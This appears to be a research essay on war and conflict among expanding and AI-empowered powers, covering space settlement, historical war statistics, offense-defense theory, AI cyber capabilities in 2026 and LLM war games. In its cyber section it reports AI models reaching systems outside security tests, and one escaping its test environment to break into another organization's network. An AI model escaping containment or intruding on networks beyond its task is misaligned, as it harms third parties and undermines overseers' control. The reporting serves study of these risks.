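In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that competition among settlers would favor those who expand fastest, whatever else they value. Suppose one group stops for a year at each star to build new probes, and another stops for ten years to build cities as well and leave something for later generations. After 100 stops, the first group is 900 years ahead, and it has reached every star first and used up whatever helped it move on. The settlers at the frontier would increasingly be those who cared only about speed.

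Armstrong and Sandberg reply that this assumes many short hops. A power that can send probes straight to distant galaxies needs only two or three stages, which leaves few generations for values to drift toward speed. If there is only one stop on the way, the group that hurries gains only nine years.

This is a good reply to the argument about evolution, but rivals would still have a reason to waste energy on speed. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, a probe at 99.9 percent of the speed of light would reach a galaxy a billion light-years away about 9 million years sooner than one at 99 percent. It would take about 24 times as much energy by Armstrong and Sandberg's formulas, mostly because it needs much more fuel to stop. That is still only a little over two days of the sun's output. The waste would become serious only if rivals kept using more energy to outpace each other, and Forethought's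 *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) says it is unclear how much of a star's energy they could usefully put into this.

Hanson later applied similar reasoning to aliens in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), written with Martin, McCarter and Paulson. They describe "grabby" civilizations, which visibly change the space they occupy and expand quickly until they meet each other. They assume that advanced life needs several unlikely steps, so the chance that it has appeared on a given planet grows as a power of time. With six steps, doubling the time makes it 64 times as likely. Humans then seem to have appeared remarkably early. The paper explains this by proposing that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers.

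If the model is right, expanding powers will eventually meet rivals they could not have negotiated with beforehand. But these meetings are probably hundreds of millions of years away, so nobody on Earth has reason to rush because of them. There is no direct evidence that grabby civilizations exist.

### Whether settlement breeds war

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space would make human extinction more likely. The technology that can steer an asteroid away from Earth can also steer one toward it, and independent colonies would have no common government to stop them from fighting. In 2018, the philosopher Émile Torres made a related argument about colonies much farther apart. Settlers on different worlds would develop different bodies, minds and beliefs, and would come to fear each other. No central government could keep order when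 its messages took years to arrive, and deterrence would be unreliable, so each colony would have a reason to strike first.

Matthew Rendall, in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), questions why distant space settlements would go to war. Bolivia and Bhutan don't fight, because they have little to do with each other. Distance would also weaken many weapons. This argument is convincing while there are unclaimed stars nearby, since sending a probe to an empty system is easier than conquering an occupied one. It is weaker once settlers have claimed everything, or if one settlement fears what another might build.

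Stone's 2025 essay on interstellar travel argues that a single reckless colony could cause a disaster that destroys a whole galaxy, so the danger depends less on anyone wanting a war. One example is *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical event in which space collapses into a more stable state and the collapse spreads at the speed of light. With billions of independent colonies, even a tiny risk from each would make disaster almost certain.

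In the debate that followed, the philosopher Toby Ord offered a simple model in which each planet has a 10 percent chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet. With one planet, civilization has about a 10 percent chance of ending each century. With six, the risk falls to about seven in a million, because survivors can resettle the planets that fail. The risk then rises as more planets are added, reaching 63 percent with a million. Ord chose the numbers only for illustration, but considered this kind of argument more robust than arguments about space wars.

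Another commenter, Michael St. Jules, objected that Stone treats the risks as too independent. If there is a 20 percent chance that physics allows a galaxy-destroying weapon, the total risk from that weapon can't exceed 20 percent, even with a billion colonies. Finnveden doubted that attackers would have the advantage, and expected people to have very capable AI, and time to find solutions, before they settled other stars. Stone later explained that "probably" in the essay's title meant just over 50 percent.

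### Dividing space before the race

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space or putting nuclear weapons in orbit. It also makes governments responsible for supervising their companies' activities in space and liable for damage to other countries, as FAS's *There Are Better Ways to Streamline Satellite Licensing* explains. But it doesn't limit how much sunlight or how many asteroids anyone may use. American law allows companies to own what they mine in space, and Stone concludes that building a Dyson swarm is currently legal. A country could therefore gain control of most of the solar system without formally claiming any of it.

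The Outer Space Treaty does not ban all weapons in space, and any member can leave with a year's notice. *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us* (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026) argues that the safeguards countries developed during the Cold War no longer work as intended. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* proposes promoting an international understanding of the treaty that would keep grabs in space from becoming permanent. It also describes how Intelsat, the international satellite organization, began under temporary agreements that members renegotiated after five years. Making the agreements temporary helped persuade other countries to join an American-led project.

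A division of space would be easiest to agree on while nobody knows who would win the race for it. In *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, Fin Moorhouse (2026) compares such deals to insurance, which people can buy only before lightning strikes the house. Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of taking the whole solar system, and each values half of it 90 percent as much as all of it. If the whole is worth 1, an equal split is worth 0.9 to each and racing is worth 0.5. Once one of them has a 95 percent chance of winning, it prefers to race, because racing is then worth 0.95 to it.

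An agreement among settlers in different galaxies would need local enforcement, since neighbors might take millions of years to learn of an attack and respond. *A nightwatchman on every probe* develops an idea from a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends how governments should manage AI. Every probe would carry a superintelligent AI that remained stronger than the colony it accompanied. The AI would stop the colony from seizing others' resources, racing wastefully, or launching probes without a guard of their own, but would otherwise let it govern itself.

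A flaw shared by all the guards would make every colony vulnerable at once, but varying their designs would make it more likely that at least one was flawed. A bad set of rules might also become permanent. Forethought would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only a narrow code. Rivals would also have to agree before the first unguarded probe left. A pursuer at 99.9 percent of the speed of light would have to travel 110 light-years to catch a probe that left a year earlier at 99 percent, and the probe could stop at any star along the way and start building.

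## The record of past wars

Nobody can test a theory about wars between stars, but researchers can count the wars that states have fought on Earth. These counts are evidence about whether a world with many great powers is more warlike, how deadly wars can become, and whether states fight more when attack is easy. Much of the data comes from the Correlates of War project, which lists wars between states since the early 19th century that killed at least 1,000 people in battle.

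### Two powers or many

During the Cold War, political scientists argued about whether a *bipolar* world, with two dominant powers, was safer than a multipolar one. Kenneth Waltz thought it was, because each superpower could deter the other without its allies' help and so was free to restrain them, as the United States did when Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956. In a multipolar world, he argued, a state had to divide its attention among several rivals and might misjudge one.

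Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, took the opposite view, that more major powers make the world more stable. A world of *n* powers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Any pair might fight or cooperate, and an enemy in one dispute could be an ally in the next. Arms races would also slow, because a state with four equal rivals can give each only a quarter of the attention it could give a single rival.

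Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* tested both views on the great powers from 1815 to 1965. It separated the distribution of power from the pattern of alliances, since several strong states can still form two camps, as they did in the Second World War. Wayman counted power as bipolar when the two strongest states held more than half of the great powers' combined capabilities. By this measure, power was multipolar 34 percent of the time, and 27 percent of the great-power wars began in those years, slightly fewer than chance would predict.

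The wars that did begin in multipolar years were usually bigger. Three-quarters of them, including both world wars, were large, measured by how many states fought and for how long, while three-quarters of those in bipolar years were small. Wayman attributes the difference to alliances, because a power too weak to stand alone cannot risk abandoning an ally, so the ally's quarrel can draw in everyone. In 1914 Germany had only one ally in Europe, Austria-Hungary, and backed it unconditionally against Serbia.

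The results for alliances were less consistent. When alliances loosened, peace tended to follow in the 20th century, as Deutsch and Singer would expect, but war tended to follow in the 19th.

Other studies disagree, partly because they count powers differently. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita found that there was more war in the 20th century when there were more pairs of blocs. Wayman objects that this count gave a bloc made up of Finland and Mongolia the same weight as NATO. It also made the 1950s one of the most multipolar decades, though by Wayman's measure alliances were more bipolar then than at any time since the Napoleonic Wars. *A comparative test of theories of polarity and conflict*, a University of Alabama thesis, tested several definitions of polarity and controlled for other influences on war. It ranks a world with one dominant power as the most peaceful, followed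 by a world with two and then one with many.

Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, argues that three is the worst number of powers for peace, because if two combine, the third has nobody else to turn to. Other scholars expect three powers to be peaceful, because each would rescue a victim rather than face the winner alone. Motin counts today's United States, China and Russia as a three-power system, but the modern era offers no earlier clear case, so the evidence comes from the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BCE and from China in the third and sixth centuries CE.

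The number of wars in these datasets makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Testing whether the number of great powers affects war requires many separate international systems, but between 1815 and 1965 there was only one, and it always had at least four great powers. The Cold War is the main example of a world with two dominant powers, but it began just as nuclear weapons appeared, so researchers cannot tell from it whether nuclear weapons or the number of powers kept the peace. The evidence that more powers mean more frequent wars is therefore weak. Somewhat better evidence suggests that wars among many powers spread further, which would matter a great deal if AI powers relied on each other for chips or electricity.

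### How deadly wars get

The median war between states since 1823 killed about 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed more than 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many. War sizes have a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which a few events are so much larger than the rest that they dominate the total. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, illustrates this with human heights, which are not heavy-tailed. If they were, and the average height stayed the same, 180 million Americans would be 17 centimeters tall, nearly 60,000 would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

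The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the mid-20th century that wars begin at random, at a constant average rate, and that their sizes follow a *power law*. Under a power law, each time the size grows by a fixed factor, the number of wars at least that large falls by a fixed factor. Clauset tested both patterns on 95 wars between 1823 and 2003, in results first published in 2018, and found that they fit. Among wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the share that reach size *x* is proportional to *x*^(−0.53). So about 30 percent of the wars that reach 10,000 deaths go on to reach 100,000, and 9 percent reach a million.

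Clauset estimates a 43 percent chance per century of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War, but the estimate depends heavily on that single war. Of the 95 wars in the data, only the Second World War was that deadly. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, or about 52 per century. If each has a 1 in 95 chance of being that deadly, the chance that at least one of the 52 will be is 1 − (94/95)^52, or 42 percent, which is nearly the same as Clauset's estimate.

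The years since 1945 have looked much more peaceful. Clauset calls a war large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, which puts it in the deadliest quarter of wars. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, one every 6.2 years, but only five began between 1940 and 2003, one every 12.8 years. This "long peace" could be luck, though some scholars see it as a real change in how states behave. Clauset simulated histories in which the underlying risk never changed, and found a 62 percent chance of a period at least as peaceful. The present pattern would have to last about another century before statisticians could distinguish it from luck.

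Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, reached a similar conclusion from about 2,000 years of history, focusing on conflicts with more than 50,000 deaths. They found that the time since the last such conflict does not help predict the next one. In Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), they add that anyone who judges the risk from yearly changes in the average will underestimate it. In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller also argued that wars had not become less likely to escalate.

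These results count against confidence in the long peace, but they do not prove that nothing changed. Clauset accepts that the risk may have fallen, though not dramatically. A study that begins in 1823 can also miss an older trend. Fearon's *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* reports that the strongest states fought each other about 18 times per century before 1800 and only 5 times per century after Napoleon, a decline that began long before nuclear weapons. But the later wars were much bloodier, and the five great-power wars of the 20th century killed an average of 4.3 million soldiers each.

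Some apparent declines in war come from the choice of denominator. As the United Nations grew from 51 members to 193, the number of possible pairs of members rose from 1,275 to 18,528. If the number of wars each year had stayed the same, the rate per pair would have fallen by 93 percent. Clauset objects that this calculation treats every pair as equally likely to fight, regardless of what the others do. Dividing war deaths by world population has a similar effect, because it assumes that a war in Yemen should become deadlier when Canada's population grows.

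*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) used yearly death estimates for 1946 to 2008 and found that wars become very large mainly because the fighting intensifies, and less because they last a long time. A civil war in Ethiopia had killed about 650 people in 25 years by 2008, while the Chinese civil war killed more than a million in its last four years. Deaths in a given year were about as likely to rise tenfold from the year before as to fall tenfold. Civil wars tended to de-escalate once they became very large, but wars between states remained at risk of escalating further. This contrast is tentative because the data included only 22 international wars.

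Researchers cannot reliably extend the fitted curve to wars larger than any in the data. Of the 52 wars expected in a century, about 28 would pass 7,061 deaths, and the curve gives each of those a 0.06 percent chance of killing more than 8.2 billion people. That amounts to a 1.7 percent chance per century of a war with more battle deaths than there are people. Cirillo and Taleb avoid this result by capping the number of deaths, but a cap does not show how likely a war is to kill one billion people rather than 100 million.

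Past wars are a limited guide to how destructive future wars could be, because the most destructive weapons have hardly been used in them. In a comment on an essay by Maxwell Tabarrok, the writer Gwern points out that engineers could build nuclear bombs far larger than any in today's arsenals, or bombs designed to leave lasting radiation over huge areas. Fewer than ten states have ever been able to consider building such weapons. Their restraint over a few decades is little evidence of what would happen if many more actors had the choice, and there are no data on weapons that AI has yet to invent.

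### Whether easy conquest causes war

*Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy, or when leaders believe it is. Easy conquest tempts aggressors, frightens their neighbors, and rewards whoever strikes first. For example, a surprise attack might turn a state's two-to-one disadvantage in forces into a two-to-one advantage. The state still could not conquer its enemy if conquest took three times the defender's forces, but it could if conquest took only one and a half times.

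Van Evera's main test covers Europe since the French Revolution:

| Period | Military factors favored | Military and diplomatic factors together favored | Leaders believed these together favored | War among great powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Defense | Neither | Neither | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Attack | Attack | Attack | High |
| 1815–1856 | Defense | Defense | Defense | Low |
| 1856–1871 | Neither | Attack | Attack | Medium |
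| 1871–1890 | Defense | Defense | Defense | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defense | Defense | Attack | High |
| 1919–1945 | Attack | Attack | Attack | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defense | Defense | Defense | Low |

The likelihood of war is tied more closely to leaders' beliefs about the balance between attack and defense than to the actual balance. Belief and reality differed most clearly in 1890–1918, when Europe's generals expected quick victories although machine guns, barbed wire and trenches had made attack very hard.

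Van Evera also tested the theory on ancient China, where war became more savage as larger armies and better siege engines made conquest easier, and on the United States. The United States, protected by two oceans, has fought other great powers only three times, while Britain, France, Russia and Germany averaged five. Van Evera considers both tests fairly weak, because little is known about Chinese politics in that period and because American democracy might explain the American record. The European test is stronger, but Van Evera made all the ratings himself and knew when the wars had occurred.

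Fearon objects that the result of the European test depends mostly on diplomacy. Van Evera counts Britain's readiness to help victims of aggression as an advantage for defense. Saying that war is rarer under those conditions comes close to saying that it is rarer when states try to prevent it. But in Van Evera's own ratings, military factors alone match the level of war in six of the eight periods, the same number as when diplomacy is included.

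Fearon infers the balance between attack and defense from how wars were fought. Long wars with many sieges suggest that defense was strong, while short wars with decisive battles suggest that attack was. Between 1648 and 1789, the median war involving a great power lasted four years, and great powers fought each other 20 times. Between 1815 and 1913, the median was under ten months, and they fought each other four times. By this measure, great powers fought each other less often when attack was easier, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

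One possible reason is that decisive wars are more dangerous for leaders. Suppose two rulers each value a share of territory at its square root, so that losing everything hurts more than winning everything helps. If war brings total victory or total defeat with equal chances, it is worth 0.5 to each, the same as a guaranteed quarter of the territory, so both prefer any division that gives each more than a quarter. If victory, defeat and a stalemate that leaves each with half are equally likely, war is worth about 0.57, and each ruler needs at least 32% of the territory to accept peace. Because the second war is less risky, there are fewer peaceful divisions that both rulers prefer to fighting.

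Some evidence fits this explanation. No great power lost its monarch because of a military defeat between 1648 and the French Revolution. From 1815 to 1975, 44 percent of the governments that started and lost a war were violently replaced during the war or within three years of its end. Van Evera accepts Fearon's logic but replies that very few policymakers have cited the strength of attack as a reason for caution.

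Fearon also notes two facts that favor the standard theory. Great powers have not fought each other since nuclear weapons made conquest so dangerous, and 88 percent of the wars between states since 1815 involved neighbors or states less than 150 miles apart by water. Neighbors can reach each other more easily, although they also have more to quarrel about.

The disagreement persists partly because scholars measure different things. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* responds to critics who say the balance has no agreed definition and can't be measured by defining it as the ratio of the attacker's costs to the defender's. Even with a definition, it is easy to mistake one side's lead for an advantage of attack. In the 1930s, mainly Germany had learned to use tanks well, yet scholars often say that tanks favored attack in that period. In the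 1970s, when NATO and the Warsaw Pact both had large tank armies, many analysts thought the front between them favored defense. Similarly, an easy victory by the only power with AI-directed drones would not show what happens when both sides have them.

### The dispute over whether the balance changes

*The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) argues that past technological revolutions give little reason to expect AI to change the balance between offense and defense. War deaths per person vary greatly from year to year but show almost no long-term trend from 1400 to 2013, although armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s without giving hackers control of the internet. Reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. Tabarrok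 suggests that attackers also have to defend themselves, so a technology that helps attack more than defense, or the reverse, may not change who wins.

Ben Stewart replied in a comment on the essay that many things besides technology affect war deaths. Castles helped defenders until cannons could break them, and machine guns helped defenders until tanks appeared. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* adds that war deaths can rise under either condition, because easy attack may cause more wars while strong defense may prolong them, as it did in the First World War. How much land the strongest states hold might be a better measure than war deaths. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land, far more than the four strongest groups could have held 100,000 years ago.

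This objection succeeds against the use of death rates. Tabarrok's computing example is harder to dismiss because it concerns attacks themselves, though governments keep much of their hacking secret. Even a stable long-term balance would not protect everyone, since a brief advantage can be enough to destroy a society permanently. If an AI could run its machines without people, it could also poison the air without endangering itself, so Tabarrok's explanation for stability would not apply.

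*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* also points out that the worst wars have become deadlier. Annual war deaths never exceeded 100 per 100,000 people worldwide before 1600, but have done so several times in each century since. A commenter replied that older wars could be just as deadly locally. The English Civil War killed about 4.5 percent of the population but hardly affected the world total. On this view, the main change is that more of the world now fights at the same time, which fits Wayman's finding about wars that spread through alliances.

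### What carries over to AI powers

The historical evidence applies best to states that fight with AI but keep human leaders, who can still lose their cities and their power. Van Evera's finding about beliefs may be especially relevant to these states, because nobody will have tested most of the new weapons in a major war, and generals could overrate attack as badly as they did before 1914.

The evidence is a poorer guide to an AI that can copy itself. Fearon's explanation for the peaceful 19th century depends on rulers' fear of losing power, which an AI with copies in many countries might not share. Distance would protect its enemies less, because it might already have copies in their data centers. It would also be harder to count the powers, because ten copies in ten countries could act as one power or as ten, and counting states would not show which.

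Faster decisions and production could change how wars grow. Clauset and colleagues note that repeated escalation is difficult because states have to build new forces or take resources from civilians. Automated factories could make escalation much easier. If losses rose tenfold every month, a clash that killed 100 people in its first month would kill 10 million in its sixth. Fin Moorhouse, commenting on Tabarrok's essay, suggests that speed would favor attackers if some part of the defense, such as human approval, could not speed up. A one-day delay could be fatal against an attack that takes an hour, though it hardly matters against an invasion that takes a month. Faster fighting could also show sooner which side is stronger, leading to an earlier settlement if the two sides had time to negotiate.

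Battle deaths would also be a poor measure of a war fought by an AI with no population of its own. Two sides with robot armies could destroy most of each other's industry and kill fewer than 1,000 soldiers, too few for the Correlates of War project to list the conflict as a war. An engineered disease could kill millions of civilians without adding to the count of battle deaths. Clauset's curve describes neither case, because it is based on wars in which both sides lost their own people, and those losses were often a reason to stop.

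## Observations of AI in present conflicts and cyber operations

States have used AI in conventional wars, and hackers have used it to break into networks, but nothing up to December 2026 comes close to a war between AI powers. These uses provide early evidence about quantities that the formal models only assume, such as the lag between rivals and the time it takes to attack or defend.

### How close the rivals are

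In June 2026, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimated the gap in hacking skill between models from two leading American developers. It combined about fifteen tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three, a gap of four months. The margins of error are wide (3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview, 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5), so the real gap could be close to zero or most of a year.

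Some observers had concluded that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good, partly from results for an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and partly from tests that were too easy to show the difference between them. A government that has to judge a foreign laboratory's secret models could make a much larger mistake. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, a mistake about the lag can be enough to start a war.

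Models from other American developers scored lower on a test that requires carrying out an entire cyber operation. According to figures that Epoch AI collected from the companies, Anthropic's Mythos 5 completed 36.7 percent of its attempts and Mythos Preview 29.2 percent. Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed none, though Gemini 3 Pro was an older model.

The evidence on China is less precise. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), which ranks AI models by their ability to attack networks, finds that American and Chinese models both have meaningful offensive skills and that the rest of the world is catching up quickly. Booz Allen is a consultancy that sells cyber services to the US government, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. The report's more useful point is that how dangerous a model is also depends on its tools and the freedom its operator gives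 it. A country with a weaker model could therefore partly catch up by building better software around it.

Many attacks don't need the best model. The startup AISLE claims that some small *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. A lead of a few months may therefore matter mainly against the hardest targets.

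### Breaking into a protected network

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a much better protected network in every completed run. The designers had not planted a way in, so the models found one themselves by running experiments and building their own tools. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

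GPT-6.2 Astra's median break-in took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 each, $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 runs. Murphy and Stone had feared what such a drop in time and cost would mean for firms with old software.

A modest gain in skill may be enough to take a model from consistently failing at long cyberattacks to consistently succeeding. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test by the security company Irregular, found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 100 percent of short network-attack exercises and GPT-5.6 Sol at 94 percent. Suppose an attack has 50 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets 94 percent of steps right would complete about 5 percent of its attacks (0.94^50), while one that gets 99 percent right would complete about 60 percent. Real models can retry a failed step, which narrows the gap, but a small lead could still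 decide whether a power can carry out a long operation at all.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that made the attack easier. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. One important Windows defense was off, and the computers lacked the latest patches. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

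The absence of defenders probably matters most, because models have become better at breaking in but not much better at hiding. In Irregular's exercises on evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 percent. An alert security team would have had about 15 hours to notice a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI's result shows a clear gain in attackers' skill, but it can't show whether they would beat an active defender.

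### Attacks outside the laboratory

Real attacks have grown more slowly than this skill. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by September 2026 software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. In late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary precautions could have prevented nearly everything the agency saw. The attackers' tools were also easy to detect, though future tools may not be.

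The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the most prominent of these tools. Booz Allen mentions a reported campaign in August 2026 in which suspected Chinese operators used autonomous AI against several government organizations in another Asian country.

AI systems have also broken into real networks without anyone intending it. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached systems outside the tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. But in July, one model discovered new flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into another organization's working network. None of these accidents started a conflict. If a military's model accidentally broke into a foreign command network, however, the victim might not believe it was an accident.

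Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now. It is easy to check whether an AI's attack has succeeded, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A defending AI works on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent, so a person has to approve its actions.

If this argument is right, AI will probably shorten attack time more than defense time. If AI cuts attack time from 30 days to 3 in the Lag-Attack-Defense model, but human approval keeps defense time at 20 days, the attack succeeds even with no lag. But Chismon is describing civilian organizations. A government that believed it was under attack might accept breaking more systems in return for a faster defense.

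### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public and gave it to about 50 partners in a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that, after a month, the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model.

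Repairs came more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, often volunteers, who had patched 75, or about 14 percent. Some asked Anthropic to slow its reporting. In the earlier example, where each side finds half of 100 software flaws, a defender that patched only 14 percent of the flaws it found would leave the attacker about 46 usable ones, compared with 25 if it patched them all.

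The 14 percent comes from an early stage of the program, so it overstates the long-run problem. Companies can also patch flaws faster when the code is their own. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for businesses, its users patched over 2,100 flaws with a publicly available model. By November the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

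Observers disagree about how much of this is due to Mythos Preview. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that it finds flaws better than other models and criticizes Anthropic for withholding the details. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws reported by 21 major organizations in May was 262 percent above their 2025 baseline, but thinks a surge in spending could explain the increase. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models. Epoch AI considers the improvement in exploiting known flaws much clearer. That skill mainly helps attackers, although defenders can use it to confirm that a suspected flaw is real.

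The most encouraging result for defense came from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Developers had already checked it with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw. This is what the model of software flaws predicts when both sides search hard enough, but few programs have had as much scrutiny as curl.

Glasswing has therefore helped defense where owners can patch quickly, partly because defenders got the model first. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch, not counting the time users take to install the patch. If an attacker can exploit a flaw within a day, a defender needs a head start of about 13 days to have the patch ready in time. In a war, a power could give its own companies that head start, but it could hardly count on its enemy to give them one too.

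### Weaknesses in encryption

In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Software patches cannot repair weaknesses of this kind. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

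AI had advanced quickly in this field. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a newer digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

The discovery helps attackers, because the weaknesses have always existed and only the ability to find them is new. Early disclosure gives defenders a chance to catch up. The companies told the US government, withheld their methods and moved up the replacement of their own encryption to the first half of 2027. Everyone else has to replace theirs too, and until they do, anyone who finds the same weaknesses may be able to use them. Two companies made such discoveries separately, so a third probably could too.

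The episode also creates the kind of private information that makes bargaining harder. Other governments know that Washington has heard about the weaknesses, but they can't tell whether it will use them only for defense. Even the public warnings were hard to interpret. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting statements unsettled markets.

### AI in wars being fought

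In Ukraine, both armies have relied on cheap drones and on jamming, which cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Engineers responded with software that lets a drone follow its target by itself at the end of its flight. Drones have also made it dangerous to gather troops or vehicles near the front, which makes ground attacks harder. This fits Fearon's expectation that AI will favor defense in conventional fighting. But humans still pilot most of the drones, and the effect probably comes more from the number of drones than from AI.

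In the American war with Iran in 2026, AI helped attackers choose targets faster. According to the technology news site The Decoder, American forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days. They missed a note in their records identifying one target as a school, and US investigators considered them likely responsible for the strike on it. The records were in an aging database, so the mistake was not purely an AI error. Some targeting experts hope AI will prevent such mistakes by checking targets against public maps.

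Speed makes human review harder. A team that could properly examine 100 targets a day would need a month to examine 3,000. Commanders who want to strike within days must assign many more reviewers or let each one spend less time on a target.

During the war with Iran, American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship after an analyst using AI mistook its cargo for parts of a nuclear weapons program, CNN reported (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

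AI may also make forces easier to find. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Chinese firm Jing'an claims to have tracked more than 100 American warships and dozens of military aircraft within days by comparing ship and flight data. American officials doubt that such firms can penetrate stealth communications, but are still concerned by their rise. Surface ships are much easier to find than submarines, so the claim, even if true, would not endanger a second strike. But it illustrates the kind of advance that worries Winter-Levy and Lalwani, which is better analysis of existing data.

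### Strikes on data centers

The strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf during the war with Iran, and the later ones in Russia and Ukraine, also support the prediction that computing power will become a target. They are weaker evidence for the more specific prediction that states will attack computing power to stop a rival from building better AI. Banks and payment systems relied on the Gulf sites, so those sites would be attractive targets even if AI did not exist.

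A strike meant to slow a rival's progress would more likely target the data centers where companies train their most advanced models. Many of the largest are in the United States and China, so hitting them would mean attacking a nuclear power's homeland. Neither country has bombed the other's data centers, but this is also weak evidence of restraint, since they are not at war and neither appears to believe the other is about to gain sole control of superintelligence.

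## Experiments with language models and human players

Researchers use games to study choices like those two governments would face if each feared the other's superintelligence, because they cannot run such experiments on real governments. Most of these games use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as players, and a few use people.

### Adding a third player

The most direct test of whether more powers mean more war is a game in Maxim Chupilkin's *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*. In each period, players choose to attack or do nothing. The game ends when someone attacks or after ten periods, but the players don't know about the ten-period limit. The prompt ranks the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma, so a player does best by attacking while the other does nothing and worst by doing nothing while the other attacks.

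Chupilkin ran 20 games with each of four models under each of four conditions, 320 games in all. War broke out in 65 percent of the two-player games and 81.3 percent of the three-player games.

Part of this rise comes from adding a third player that might attack. If 35 percent of two-player games stay peaceful and the players choose independently, each holds back with probability √0.35, or 0.59. Three such players would all hold back with probability 0.59^3, or 0.21, so war would break out in 79 percent of games even if no player became more aggressive. That would explain nearly the whole rise.

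That calculation treats the four models as one average player, however, and they behaved very differently. Repeating it for each model gives a lower figure:

| Model | War with two players | War expected with three, from arithmetic alone | War observed with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemini | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 30% |
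| All four | 65% | 71% | 81% |

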